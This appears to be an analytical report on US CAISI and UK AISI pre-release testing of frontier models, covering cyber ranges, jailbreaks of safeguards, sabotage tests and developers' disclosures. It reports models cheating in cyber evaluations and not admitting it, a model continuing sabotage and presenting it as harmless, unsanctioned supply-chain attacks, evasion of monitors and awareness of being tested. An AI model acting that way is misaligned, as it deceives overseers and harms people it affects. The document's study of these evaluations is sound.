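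A month later, o1 scored 48% and the upgraded Claude, now a comparison model, scored 49%, an apparent drop of eight points from the first report. This may be partly because CAISI first tested a pre-release version. But that cannot explain why the June version of Claude fell from 46% to 30%, since it had been public all along and had the same version number in both reports.

CAISI had changed the test. In the first round each model got five attempts per task and 60 messages per attempt. In the second it got ten attempts and either 100 messages or two hours, whichever ran out first. The second average also covers only eight tasks, although the text mentions nine. Leaving out the missing task barely changes the earlier scores, so it does not account for the drop. The cause could be the new limits, other changes to the set-up or chance. In any case, a 16-point fall in an unchanged model is larger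 than the upgraded Claude's lead in the first report. That is a reason not to compare scores between the two reports, and to be cautious about small gaps within either one.

UK AISI used 14 groups of tasks, more than half of them adapted from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The tasks would take a human expert between five minutes and 20 hours. In general reasoning, which included answering questions by browsing the web, the upgraded Claude scored 47% against 35% for GPT-4o. In software engineering, it scored only two points higher than the June version. The upgraded Claude and o1 both almost always failed the two groups of machine-learning tasks.

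o1's software score of 50% against 67% for the upgraded Claude looks like a clear defeat. Much of the gap comes from one group of tasks, in which the agent has to notice when its tools are faulty. o1 succeeded on 24% of attempts at these tasks, while the older o1-preview managed 73%. It is unlikely that OpenAI's newer model was really so much worse at this. The version of o1 that the testers received had known problems with using tools and formatting its answers, and this group of tasks depends on both. The testers had worked around the problems as well as they could, and they warned that a better-optimised version might do better on many of the tests.

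The o1 report also includes a group of tasks called Avoid Shutdown. The agent has to keep a program working after the agent is switched off, while an adversary tries to stop the program. o1 succeeded on 11% of attempts and the upgraded Claude on 21%. The testers told the models what to do, so these scores are not evidence that either model would resist being switched off.

### Safeguards

Only the Claude report covers safeguards. Both bodies tried jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and both got past Claude's protections most of the time.

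CAISI took harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection and had an automated grader score the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. When CAISI made the requests directly, 98% of the answers scored 1. Under each of four attacks, at least half of the answers scored 4 or 5, and at least 14% scored 5.

A language model graded the answers, so these percentages depend on its accuracy. CAISI adjusted the grader until its scores were close to those staff had given 50 sample answers. The adjusted grader matched the staff scores exactly on 32 of the 50 and was within one point on 47. Because CAISI checked the grader on the same 50 answers it had used to adjust it, agreement on new answers was probably somewhat lower. The main finding would hold even with considerable grading error, but the exact percentages might change.

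UK AISI mostly measured compliance, meaning whether the model gave relevant help at all. Its main attack got Claude to comply with HarmBench requests in 77.8% of single attempts. Over five attempts at each request, Claude complied at least once with 97.8% of them. On a private set of requests about criminal activity, the figures were 71.8% and 85.3%. When Claude acted as an agent with tools, a different attack raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

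It is hard to say whether the upgrade made Claude safer. The main attack had succeeded in 98.7% of single HarmBench attempts against the June version, and the new model resisted it better. A second attack succeeded more often against the new model (35.7%, up from 25.0%), and a third succeeded much less often. UK AISI had not adapted any of these attacks to the new model, as a determined attacker could have done. It concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop determined people from getting answers to malicious requests, and noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other public models.

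For most of its tests, UK AISI did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. However, it gave Claude a set of difficult but harmless science questions with and without the main attack, and accuracy was nearly the same (60.1% and 60.6%), which suggests that the attack did not make the model less capable. Neither body tested protections outside the model, such as a developer's monitoring of its users.

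According to the appendix on CAISI's grader, the grader was a "helpful-only" version of the upgraded Claude, which was unavailable to the public and would not refuse to read harmful material. Anthropic had therefore provided at least one model with reduced safeguards, although neither the company nor CAISI had mentioned this when they announced their agreement. After UK AISI tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* had inferred that UK AISI got only shallow access, because Anthropic would otherwise have said so. That may have been true in June, but Anthropic's silence about the grader model shows that a developer's silence is poor evidence of shallow access. The report mentions the helpful-only version only as a grader, so it is unclear whether CAISI also used it to measure what Claude could do.

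The testers did not explain why they left safeguards out of the o1 report. The version of o1 they had lacked some of the protections planned for release, so attacking it would have revealed little about the released product.

### The limits that the testers stated

Both reports open with a warning against reading the results as a sign of whether a model "is safe or appropriate for release". The testers call their findings preliminary and partial, and do not recommend for or against release.

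Time was the most important limit on the tests. The testers had "a limited period of access", and they did not disclose how many days they had or how many people worked on the tests. They expected ordinary users to find better ways of using the models after release, and more ways around Claude's safeguards. UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities because of time constraints and the limitations of the exercise.

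The testing effort was also limited. For the cyber tests, UK AISI tried only one agent design and did not adapt it to individual tasks. Both bodies spent much less on running the models than it would have cost to pay people for the same work, and they acknowledged that more attempts or a better design might have produced higher scores. Nearly all of these limits would lower the scores, which are therefore best read as the least the models could do, although leaked answers to public questions could have raised some of them.

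Both reports also warn that an updated version of the model could give different results. This warning mattered for o1 because the model had problems using tools. The testers planned longer evaluations after release to make up for some of these weaknesses, but UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, which lists the institute's posts, includes no such follow-up for either model.

In the Claude report, UK AISI also disclosed that it had not run some software and reasoning tasks the intended number of times, and that it might have counted some technical failures as failures by the model. There are also editing slips, such as Claude's release date appearing as both 10 and 22 October. These errors are consistent with small teams working fast, and readers can find them only because the testers published so much detail.

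### Whether any later joint report exists

No later joint report on a model before its release has been found. UK AISI's list of posts from February 2024 to 26 October 2026 includes no joint pre-deployment reports with the American body other than the two from 2024. An exercise in July 2025 tested methods for evaluating agents, but UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list the United States as a participant.

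The two bodies published together again in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined only the hacking abilities of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July but had not yet made its weights, the files needed to run it independently, available for download. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In a separate test of 41 tasks, it never achieved a full exploit, while leading American models did so in 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

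A web search for joint reports from 2026 also found only the Kimi assessment. Neither that search nor UK AISI's list covers everything CAISI has published, so they could have missed a joint report published only in the US. This seems unlikely, since UK AISI posted its own copies of the summaries of both 2024 reports. Even without published reports, the two bodies could have kept testing the same models and given the results only to developers and governments.

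## What UK AISI has published since 2025

Since the two joint reports of 2024, UK AISI has mostly published shorter pieces on its own, each about one kind of risk. It discloses much more about some risks than others. For hacking, it names the models and gives their scores, the number of attempts and the token budgets. For biology and chemistry, it publishes trends across many models without naming any.

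The fullest public record covers two models from spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. UK AISI tested both models on short hacking challenges and two cyber ranges, "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower".

### The two cyber ranges

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts without any passwords and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the model must find vulnerable machines, break into them, steal login details and move between parts of the network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from UK AISI, divides the attack into 32 steps and nine milestones. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

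Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The attacker has to get through ordinary office computers before reaching the machinery.

In both ranges, the model acts through a simple agent program. On The Last Ones, it has standard hacking tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens per attempt (a token is a word or part of a word). It probably uses much of this budget re-reading its own earlier work. When the record of an attempt gets too long, a summary replaces the older parts.

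The ranges are easier than most real targets. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the ranges have no active defenders, lack common defensive tools, and do not penalize a model for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access to them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but warns that such tests are much more complex and expensive. UK AISI has said it is building ranges with such defenders.

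### What Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did

UK AISI published three sets of cyber range results within about a month. The first, in April, covered one checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and the second covered GPT-5.5. The third, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, came out in May and covered a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

| Model | The Last Ones, full completions | The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | Cooling Tower |
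|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 | Not stated |
| Mythos Preview, April checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, results of 30 April | 2 of 10 | About 22 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, results of May | 3 of 10 | Shown only in a chart | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, May checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Shown only in a chart | 3 of 10 |

Mythos was the first model to finish The Last Ones. Its April checkpoint failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office network, so UK AISI cautioned that the failure did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 also failed in the office network.

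UK AISI's May post gives three completions for GPT-5.5 without mentioning the earlier count of two. The testers may have run the range again, or they may have used another version of the model, since The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* calls the model in the May chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber".

According to the April post, Mythos had a 73% success rate on the expert-level short challenges, with five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. No model had completed any challenge at that level before April 2025.

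The Decoder reported that UK AISI later gave success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. All four percentages are consistent with a set of 21 challenges attempted five times each. If that was the setup, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 of 105 attempts and Mythos in 72, which is effectively a tie. The gap of about 20 percentage points between these two models and the older ones is much harder to attribute to chance. It is unclear why the figure for Mythos fell from 73% to 68.6%.

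UK AISI also tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had chosen for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking how well the final version, which the public received, held up.

### What ten attempts can show

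Six completions out of ten looks like a big improvement on three. With so few attempts, though, chance alone could easily produce the difference.

One way to see this is to put a 95% confidence interval around each success rate. The Wilson interval suits small samples. If p is the observed rate, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

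Three completions in ten attempts give an interval for the true success rate of about 11% to 60% (0.356 ± 0.248), and six in ten give about 31% to 83% (0.572 ± 0.260). The intervals overlap from 31% to 60%, so a wide range of true success rates is consistent with both checkpoints' results.

Fisher's exact test compares the checkpoints directly. If they are equally good, the nine completions are equally likely to fall on any nine of the 20 attempts, which gives 167,960 possibilities. The April checkpoint gets three or fewer completions in 31,060 of these and six or more in another 31,060. Two equally good checkpoints would therefore differ by at least this much in about 37% of such comparisons (p ≈ 0.37).

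Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to tell whether the checkpoints were equally good. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need roughly 40 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that is up to four billion tokens for each checkpoint.

Cooling Tower adds some evidence of a difference between the checkpoints. The May checkpoint completed it in three of ten attempts, and the April checkpoint never did. UK AISI did not say how many attempts the April checkpoint had. If it also had ten, the difference on Cooling Tower alone gives a p-value of 0.21. A test that combines the ranges, shuffling the completions within each one separately, gives about 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual 0.05 threshold.

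The number of steps completed could add much more information, because a count of full completions doesn't distinguish an attempt that fails at step 31 from one that fails at step 2. The April checkpoint of Mythos averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, or about 220 in total. Its three full completions account for 96 of those steps, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18, slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

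For the May checkpoint, the average number of steps appears only as a line in a chart, with a shaded band from the worst attempt to the best. McFadyen and colleagues found that this line levels off before the budget runs out, at a high number of steps but below 32. The April checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens. The chart is therefore consistent with a stronger model whose remaining failures are not caused by a lack of budget. A proper test would need the number of steps in each of the 20 attempts.

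The evidence that Mythos is better than earlier models is stronger than the evidence that one checkpoint is better than the other. The evidence for Mythos over earlier models comes from the average number of steps, from more than a hundred attempts at expert challenges (if the guess about their number is right), and from outside testing. The security company XBOW ran its own tests and found that Mythos missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, The Decoder reported. Finding vulnerabilities is a different skill from carrying out a long attack, but XBOW did not use UK AISI's tasks, so a fault in those tasks can't explain its result.

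UK AISI concluded from the two checkpoints that abilities can jump without a new model release. Anthropic also gave the May checkpoint to its partners, according to The Decoder. The April post therefore covered a different version from the one those partners later used, and possibly a weaker one.

### The estimate that cyber ability doubled every 4.7 months

This much-quoted figure measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. UK AISI estimated how long a human expert would take on each task in its set of short challenges, timing people on more than a third of the tasks and using expert guesses for the rest. It then found the task length at which each model succeeded 80% of the time, and fitted an exponential curve to the best model's results at each date. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

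In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing a little under threefold each year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months since late 2024, or almost sixfold growth each year. The February estimate was internal, and the public learned of it in May.

The estimate excludes Mythos and GPT-5.5, which both did much better than the trend predicted. UK AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Both models were also near the limit of what the test can measure. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos completed all six on every attempt.

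With any single model left out, the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results for software tasks from the research organisation METR imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. These checks make it unlikely that one unusual model produced the trend, but they do not show how the token budget affects the estimate, which probably matters more.

UK AISI set a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare old and new models. Its paper *More compute, more capability* (2026) repeated the calculation with 50 million tokens and found that the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper. That would shorten the 4.7-month doubling time to about three months, although the two calculations cover different periods. For the strongest models, the larger budget raised the estimated task length from roughly two hours to 14. No model completed The Last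 Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions.

Disclosing these budgets is useful because many evaluators leave them out. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that describe evaluations, including developers' announcements, and found that 42 gave no token budget. Those 42 include UK AISI's posts on its 2024 tests of Claude and o1, so its disclosure has improved in this respect.

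### Cheating in the cyber tests

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, the opposite effect of a small budget. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that every model it had checked tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, for example by exploiting a fault in the test environment instead of the weakness it was meant to find. The models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and did not reliably admit it when asked.

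The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models cheated without being prompted to. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, the lowest rate of the five.

Neither of the Mythos posts from April and May mentions a check for cheating. Cheating is unlikely to explain the whole jump in scores, since Mythos cheated less often than GPT-5.4 and did much better. It could still account for a few successes, and in a test of ten attempts each success changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

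### Testing whether models would sabotage safety research

AI companies increasingly use their own models for research, including research on making later models safe. A model that secretly sabotaged this work could make its successors more dangerous. UK AISI has run two rounds of tests for such sabotage as part of an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic.

In the first round, published in November 2025, the AI Security Institute tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The technical report, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), describes no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to do the research. Refusals are a problem for the company and also for the testers, who cannot see how the model would have done the work.

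The second round, in April 2026, used 297 scenarios. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports on pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In each scenario, the model acted as a research agent inside an AI company and had to complete a whole task without human help. The scenarios differed in the purpose and method of the research, and in whether it threatened the model's continued operation. Other language models searched the records for signs of sabotage, and people reviewed the results.

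UK AISI found no spontaneous sabotage by any of the four models. Mythos and Opus 4.7 hardly ever refused to do the work. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, zero cases in 297 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a company that runs thousands of such tasks could see dozens of cases.

In a separate test, each model took over a task partway through, after another model had begun to sabotage it. Mythos actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. When the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos continued the sabotage, it presented its work as harmless 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI did not know why. The set-up is artificial, but a company that uses several models together could create a similar situation by accident.

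The main reason to doubt the finding of no sabotage is that the models may have known they were being tested. All four could reliably tell UK AISI's scenarios from real use when it asked them to. In another experiment that month, UK AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its research platform. The agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the people running it, despite measures meant to prevent this. The finding of no sabotage is therefore weaker evidence than the finding that Mythos sometimes continued sabotage.

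UK AISI published unflattering figures for Mythos less than three weeks after Anthropic announced the model. This is some evidence that Anthropic does not control what UK AISI publishes, even though it supplied the snapshots.

### The Trends Report and the missing names

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 combines results from more than 30 models. It is the main public source for the institute's findings on biology and chemistry. It gives numbers in both areas for the best models at each date, but does not attribute the results to named models.

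UK AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry. Experts with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and the best models beat them by up to 60%. This must mean 60% of the experts' score, not 60 percentage points. On the same scale, the report puts models almost 90% above experts who scored 44% on questions about failed experiments, and adding 90 points to 44% would exceed 100%. The best biology score was therefore about 61%.

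One study in the report comes closer to testing the real worry than any set of questions does. People without scientific training tried to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The report does not give the success rates, so readers cannot tell how many more people succeeded with a model. With an odds ratio of 4.7, the model group's success rate would be about 34% if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, and about 67% if 30% had.

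Success on a set of tasks related to self-replication rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% for two models in summer 2025. UK AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found none, although a few models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently. It then compared the safeguards of two systems released six months apart, without naming the developer of either. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older system and more than seven hours for the newer one.

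UK AISI gives two reasons for these omissions. It withholds details of its most sensitive tasks to prevent misuse, and it leaves out the names of models and companies because the report is meant to show trends, not to compare developers. Preventing misuse is a strong reason to withhold the tasks, but it does not explain why the names are missing. Publishing a named model's score on undisclosed biology questions would not reveal the biology in them. Commercial sensitivity, which ministers have cited, may be a better explanation, but the institute does not mention it in the report.

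UK AISI also explains in the report why its scores may be too low. It often cannot fine-tune the models it tests (train them further on a task), and it does not always build special software around them. In one experiment, two weeks of intensive work on the agent, probably more than most tests get, raised a leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved agent also needed only about 13% as many tokens as the original to reach a 25% success rate.

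### Newer evaluations

As of 25 November 2026, the most recent item on UK AISI's list of posts was dated 26 October. The list's newest evaluation of a single named model, dated 28 September, tested the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The institute found that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches targets by tampering with software they rely on. The institute's summary gives no rate, so the attacks could have been rare or common.

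Two posts from 26 October deal with biology. In the first, UK AISI tested whether leading coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. Some developers restrict access to such tools, which achieves little if an agent can rebuild them. In the second, UK AISI examined whether removing dangerous material from training data makes freely downloadable protein models safer. It found that the method works, but the protection may not last if someone trains the model further. These findings concern methods of protection and don't show the public how much information about biological weapons any new general-purpose model contains.

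In July the AI Security Institute also found that two freely downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Anyone can repeat at least part of such a comparison, because developers cannot withdraw the downloadable models.

In the titles and summaries on the list from 2025 and 2026, the models named as subjects of an evaluation come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Chinese companies. None come from Google, xAI or Meta, although Google DeepMind gave UK AISI its Gemini 3 model before release. Outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished tests found nothing of interest or whether the developers or the institute preferred not to publish the results.

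### When access began

UK AISI did not publish a start date for any of these evaluations, though its wording in some cases shows that it had access before release.

| Evaluation | Published | Start of access |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Before release, date undisclosed |
| Sabotage, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | Undisclosed |
| Trends Report, more than 30 unnamed models | December 2025 | Before release "in some cases" |
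| Cyber, Mythos Preview, April checkpoint | April 2026 | Before "deployment", date undisclosed |
| Sabotage, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Before release, date undisclosed |
| Sabotage, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Cyber and safeguards, GPT-5.5 | 30 April 2026 | No known date |
| Cyber, Mythos Preview, May checkpoint | May 2026 | After the April post |
| Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | No known date |
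| Cyber, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | No known date |
| Behaviour, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | No known date |

GPT-5.5 was already on general release when its test results came out, as Willison (2026) noted that day. The publication date doesn't show when the tests began, since testers can finish before a launch and publish after it.

For Mythos, "pre-deployment" is ambiguous because Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations. The tests could have begun before those organisations got the model, or only before some wider release. UK AISI published its first results six days after the announcement. This makes earlier access likely but does not prove it, since testers could probably have completed ten long attempts at each range in that time if they ran them in parallel.

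The configuration of the tested models is also only partly known. UK AISI tests models with some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report* on a July 2026 test in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The Mythos posts do not specify which filters, if any, were off. To repeat the tests, an outsider would need the tasks, the checkpoint and a description of its safeguards, and UK AISI has published none of these in full for Mythos.

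## What developers report about government testing

A developer knows which version of a model it gave the testers, what the testers told it and what it changed as a result. The US and UK governments publish little of this, so much of what the public knows about the effects of this testing comes from developers' blog posts and system cards.

Developers choose what to report about tests of their own models, and they have a commercial interest in looking careful. Their statements are most credible when they are unflattering or when the testers could easily contradict them. Their claims about how well a fix worked are the least reliable, because there is usually no second account to compare them with.

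### The September 2025 posts

On 12 September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a post about their work with CAISI and UK AISI. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers about a year of work, mostly on the company's constitutional classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get harmful answers out of a model. Both bodies tested several versions of these filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and testing continued afterwards.

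Anthropic lists five kinds of weakness, all of which let harmful material past the filters. It says it "patched" only one. Another, a universal jailbreak, led it to redesign its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. It reports better detection for two others, and was still using the last one to improve its defences. Anthropic doesn't give dates, success rates or a total number of weaknesses. It credits "government red-teamers" (people who attack a system to find its faults) without saying which body found what, so the post can't be used to compare CAISI with UK AISI.

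OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is more specific and describes the two bodies' work separately. CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and found two new flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then developed an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

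This is a rare case in which the public knows what CAISI found, how serious it was and how quickly the developer responded. CAISI used its early access to learn how the product was built and attacked it after its release, so the flaws were probably present in a product people were already using. The case is therefore not a clear example of pre-deployment testing.

In May 2025, UK AISI began working on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. UK AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to changes in the product, some to better enforcement of OpenAI's policies, and some to further training of the classifiers.

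OpenAI also relays UK AISI's opinion that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the testers were developing it. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably catch a real attacker and lead to a ban. That is plausible, but OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, so they never faced this defence. The post also includes no before-and-after measurements.

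The two posts only partly support Narayan's statement that each company had addressed dozens of vulnerabilities before releasing its models. OpenAI cites "more than a dozen" reports, and Anthropic gives no figure. Narayan may have been referring to later work, or one report may cover several vulnerabilities.

Both governments welcomed the posts. The UK AI Security Institute referred its readers to them the same day, and two weeks later NIST described them as showing "concrete security improvements" that resulted from CAISI's work with UK AISI. These notices are good evidence that the work took place and that the testers did not object to the companies' accounts, but they do not confirm that the fixes worked, because neither notice added any results.

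### Depth of access since 2024

The 2024 forum post inferred from Anthropic's silence that testers had shallow access, but by September 2025 both companies were describing deep access in some detail.

Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with safeguards still in development. It also gave them documents on how the safeguards were designed, a list of known weaknesses, and live classifier scores that showed how close an attack was to succeeding. Anthropic and the testers were in contact every day at critical times.

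OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal guidance on biological misuse, the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and versions of its models with some protections removed. UK AISI could also have individual defences switched off to test the others.

These claims are fairly credible because the testers would know if they were false. However, they describe the companies' closest collaborations, and neither company says that every model gets the same treatment. The posts also describe the depth of testing much more clearly than its length. The closest either comes to giving a duration is OpenAI's starting month of May, roughly two months before the release of ChatGPT Agent and three months before GPT-5.

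OpenAI notes that UK AISI found some failures that would have been much harder to find without its inside information. Failures that government testers find with such access are therefore a warning about what might be possible, but weaker evidence of what an ordinary attacker could do.

### What the system cards include

Developers release system cards with each major model, so the cards should be a more regular source than occasional posts. The table compares three of Anthropic's cards from 2026 with the September 2025 posts and Transformer's description of OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6. It leaves out OpenAI's later cards and those from Google, xAI, Meta and Microsoft, but the models they cover may still have been tested.

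| Document | Body named | Subject of the tests | Length and depth of access | Findings | Body's own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 post | Both | Safeguards | About a year in all; unprotected to fully protected versions, internal documents | Five kinds of weakness, not credited to either body | Short notices from both |
| OpenAI, September 2025 post | CAISI | Security of ChatGPT Agent | July 2025; early access, then the released product | Two flaws, with their effects | Short notice |
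| OpenAI, September 2025 post | UK AISI | Biological-misuse safeguards | From May 2025; reduced-safeguard models, prototypes | More than a dozen reports, few described | Short notice |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, June 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber ability, cyber safeguards, sabotage, ease of monitoring | No number of days; checkpoints, full written reasoning | Detailed, with figures | None known |
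| Anthropic, Opus 5 card, July 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber ability, sabotage | No number of days; checkpoints, full written reasoning | Detailed, with figures | None known |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, September 2026 | Neither in a heading | None under a heading for either body | None under a heading for either body | None under a heading for either body | None known |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 card, as Transformer describes it | UK AISI | Not specified | Not specified | Multiple vulnerabilities | None known |

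The cards for Fable 5 and Opus 5 include long passages that UK AISI wrote, rather than only a developer's summary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 presents its passages as verbatim. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, square brackets around the models' names suggest that someone replaced the original wording, perhaps a code name. One passage still has a placeholder where a web link should be. These details suggest light editing, but they can't show whether Anthropic left out other passages.

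UK AISI isn't named in any of the Fable 5 card's headings on chemical and biological risks. The institute usually publishes little about named models in those fields, so its absence from the headings doesn't show that it skipped the tests.

### UK AISI's tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version, with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners. UK AISI tested ability and safeguards on different versions, and the card for the two models contains its findings on both.

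UK AISI tested early checkpoints for cyber ability. Mythos 5 completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in six of ten attempts, the same number as the May checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 did not complete Cooling Tower, the industrial range.

The card also introduced a third range, Doing Life, which resembles The Last Ones but has some basic defences. Every machine runs antivirus software, old communication protocols are disabled, and network traffic must carry a cryptographic signature. No model had completed it. The best attempts reached step 21 of 23, and Mythos 5 reached that step more consistently than any other model. The range still had no active defenders, so these results don't show how well a model would do against a network whose staff respond to the attack.

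Anthropic gave UK AISI the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, UK AISI developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, UK AISI could sometimes get the model to take several consecutive harmful steps, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task.

UK AISI called these interim results from a "compressed testing window", and testing was still under way when Anthropic released the model. Charlie Maynard, the member of Parliament who complained about this window, had applied the phrase to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but in the card it refers only to the tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. UK AISI also warned against treating the time it took as a measure of the safeguards' strength, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

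According to the card, outside testers' input contributes to Anthropic's launch decisions. In this case the company could only have used the interim results.

Other testers had less success against similar protections. In a public contest, about 100,000 attempts to break almost identical safeguards on an older model produced only two jailbreaks, each for a single task. Anthropic also says an unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers to single requests. UK AISI probably did better because it developed a new attack. The contest isn't directly comparable, since contestants had to complete whole tasks and could not automate their attacks through direct access to the model.

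These results make it hard to judge Anthropic's overall conclusion that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The conclusion fits the failure to complete long tasks, but it fits less well with a jailbreak for single questions that was developed in a few hours. The card's executive summary includes the conclusion but doesn't mention UK AISI.

### Where Anthropic and UK AISI disagree

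UK AISI also tested how well people or other software could monitor Mythos 5. In one test, the model had to do an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. Against a weak monitor, it succeeded at the harmful task more than 60% of the time. The monitor scored under 60% at telling harmful runs from innocent ones, where guessing would score 50%. A stronger monitor did much better but still missed some cases.

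UK AISI concluded that Mythos 5 was better at this than Mythos Preview, and expected it to be harder to monitor than Anthropic's other models. In two tests of its own, Anthropic found Mythos 5 worse at it than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the disagreement to different tasks and monitoring set-ups, and judged Mythos 5 about as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview, or slightly easier.

Readers can't settle the question without the tasks and the records of the tests. But Anthropic published a conclusion less favourable than its own, which is good evidence that it does not simply select findings that suit it. UK AISI also tried to study whether the model would cheat or deceive when given impossible tasks, but it had too little time, and too much concern about evaluation awareness, to be confident in the results.

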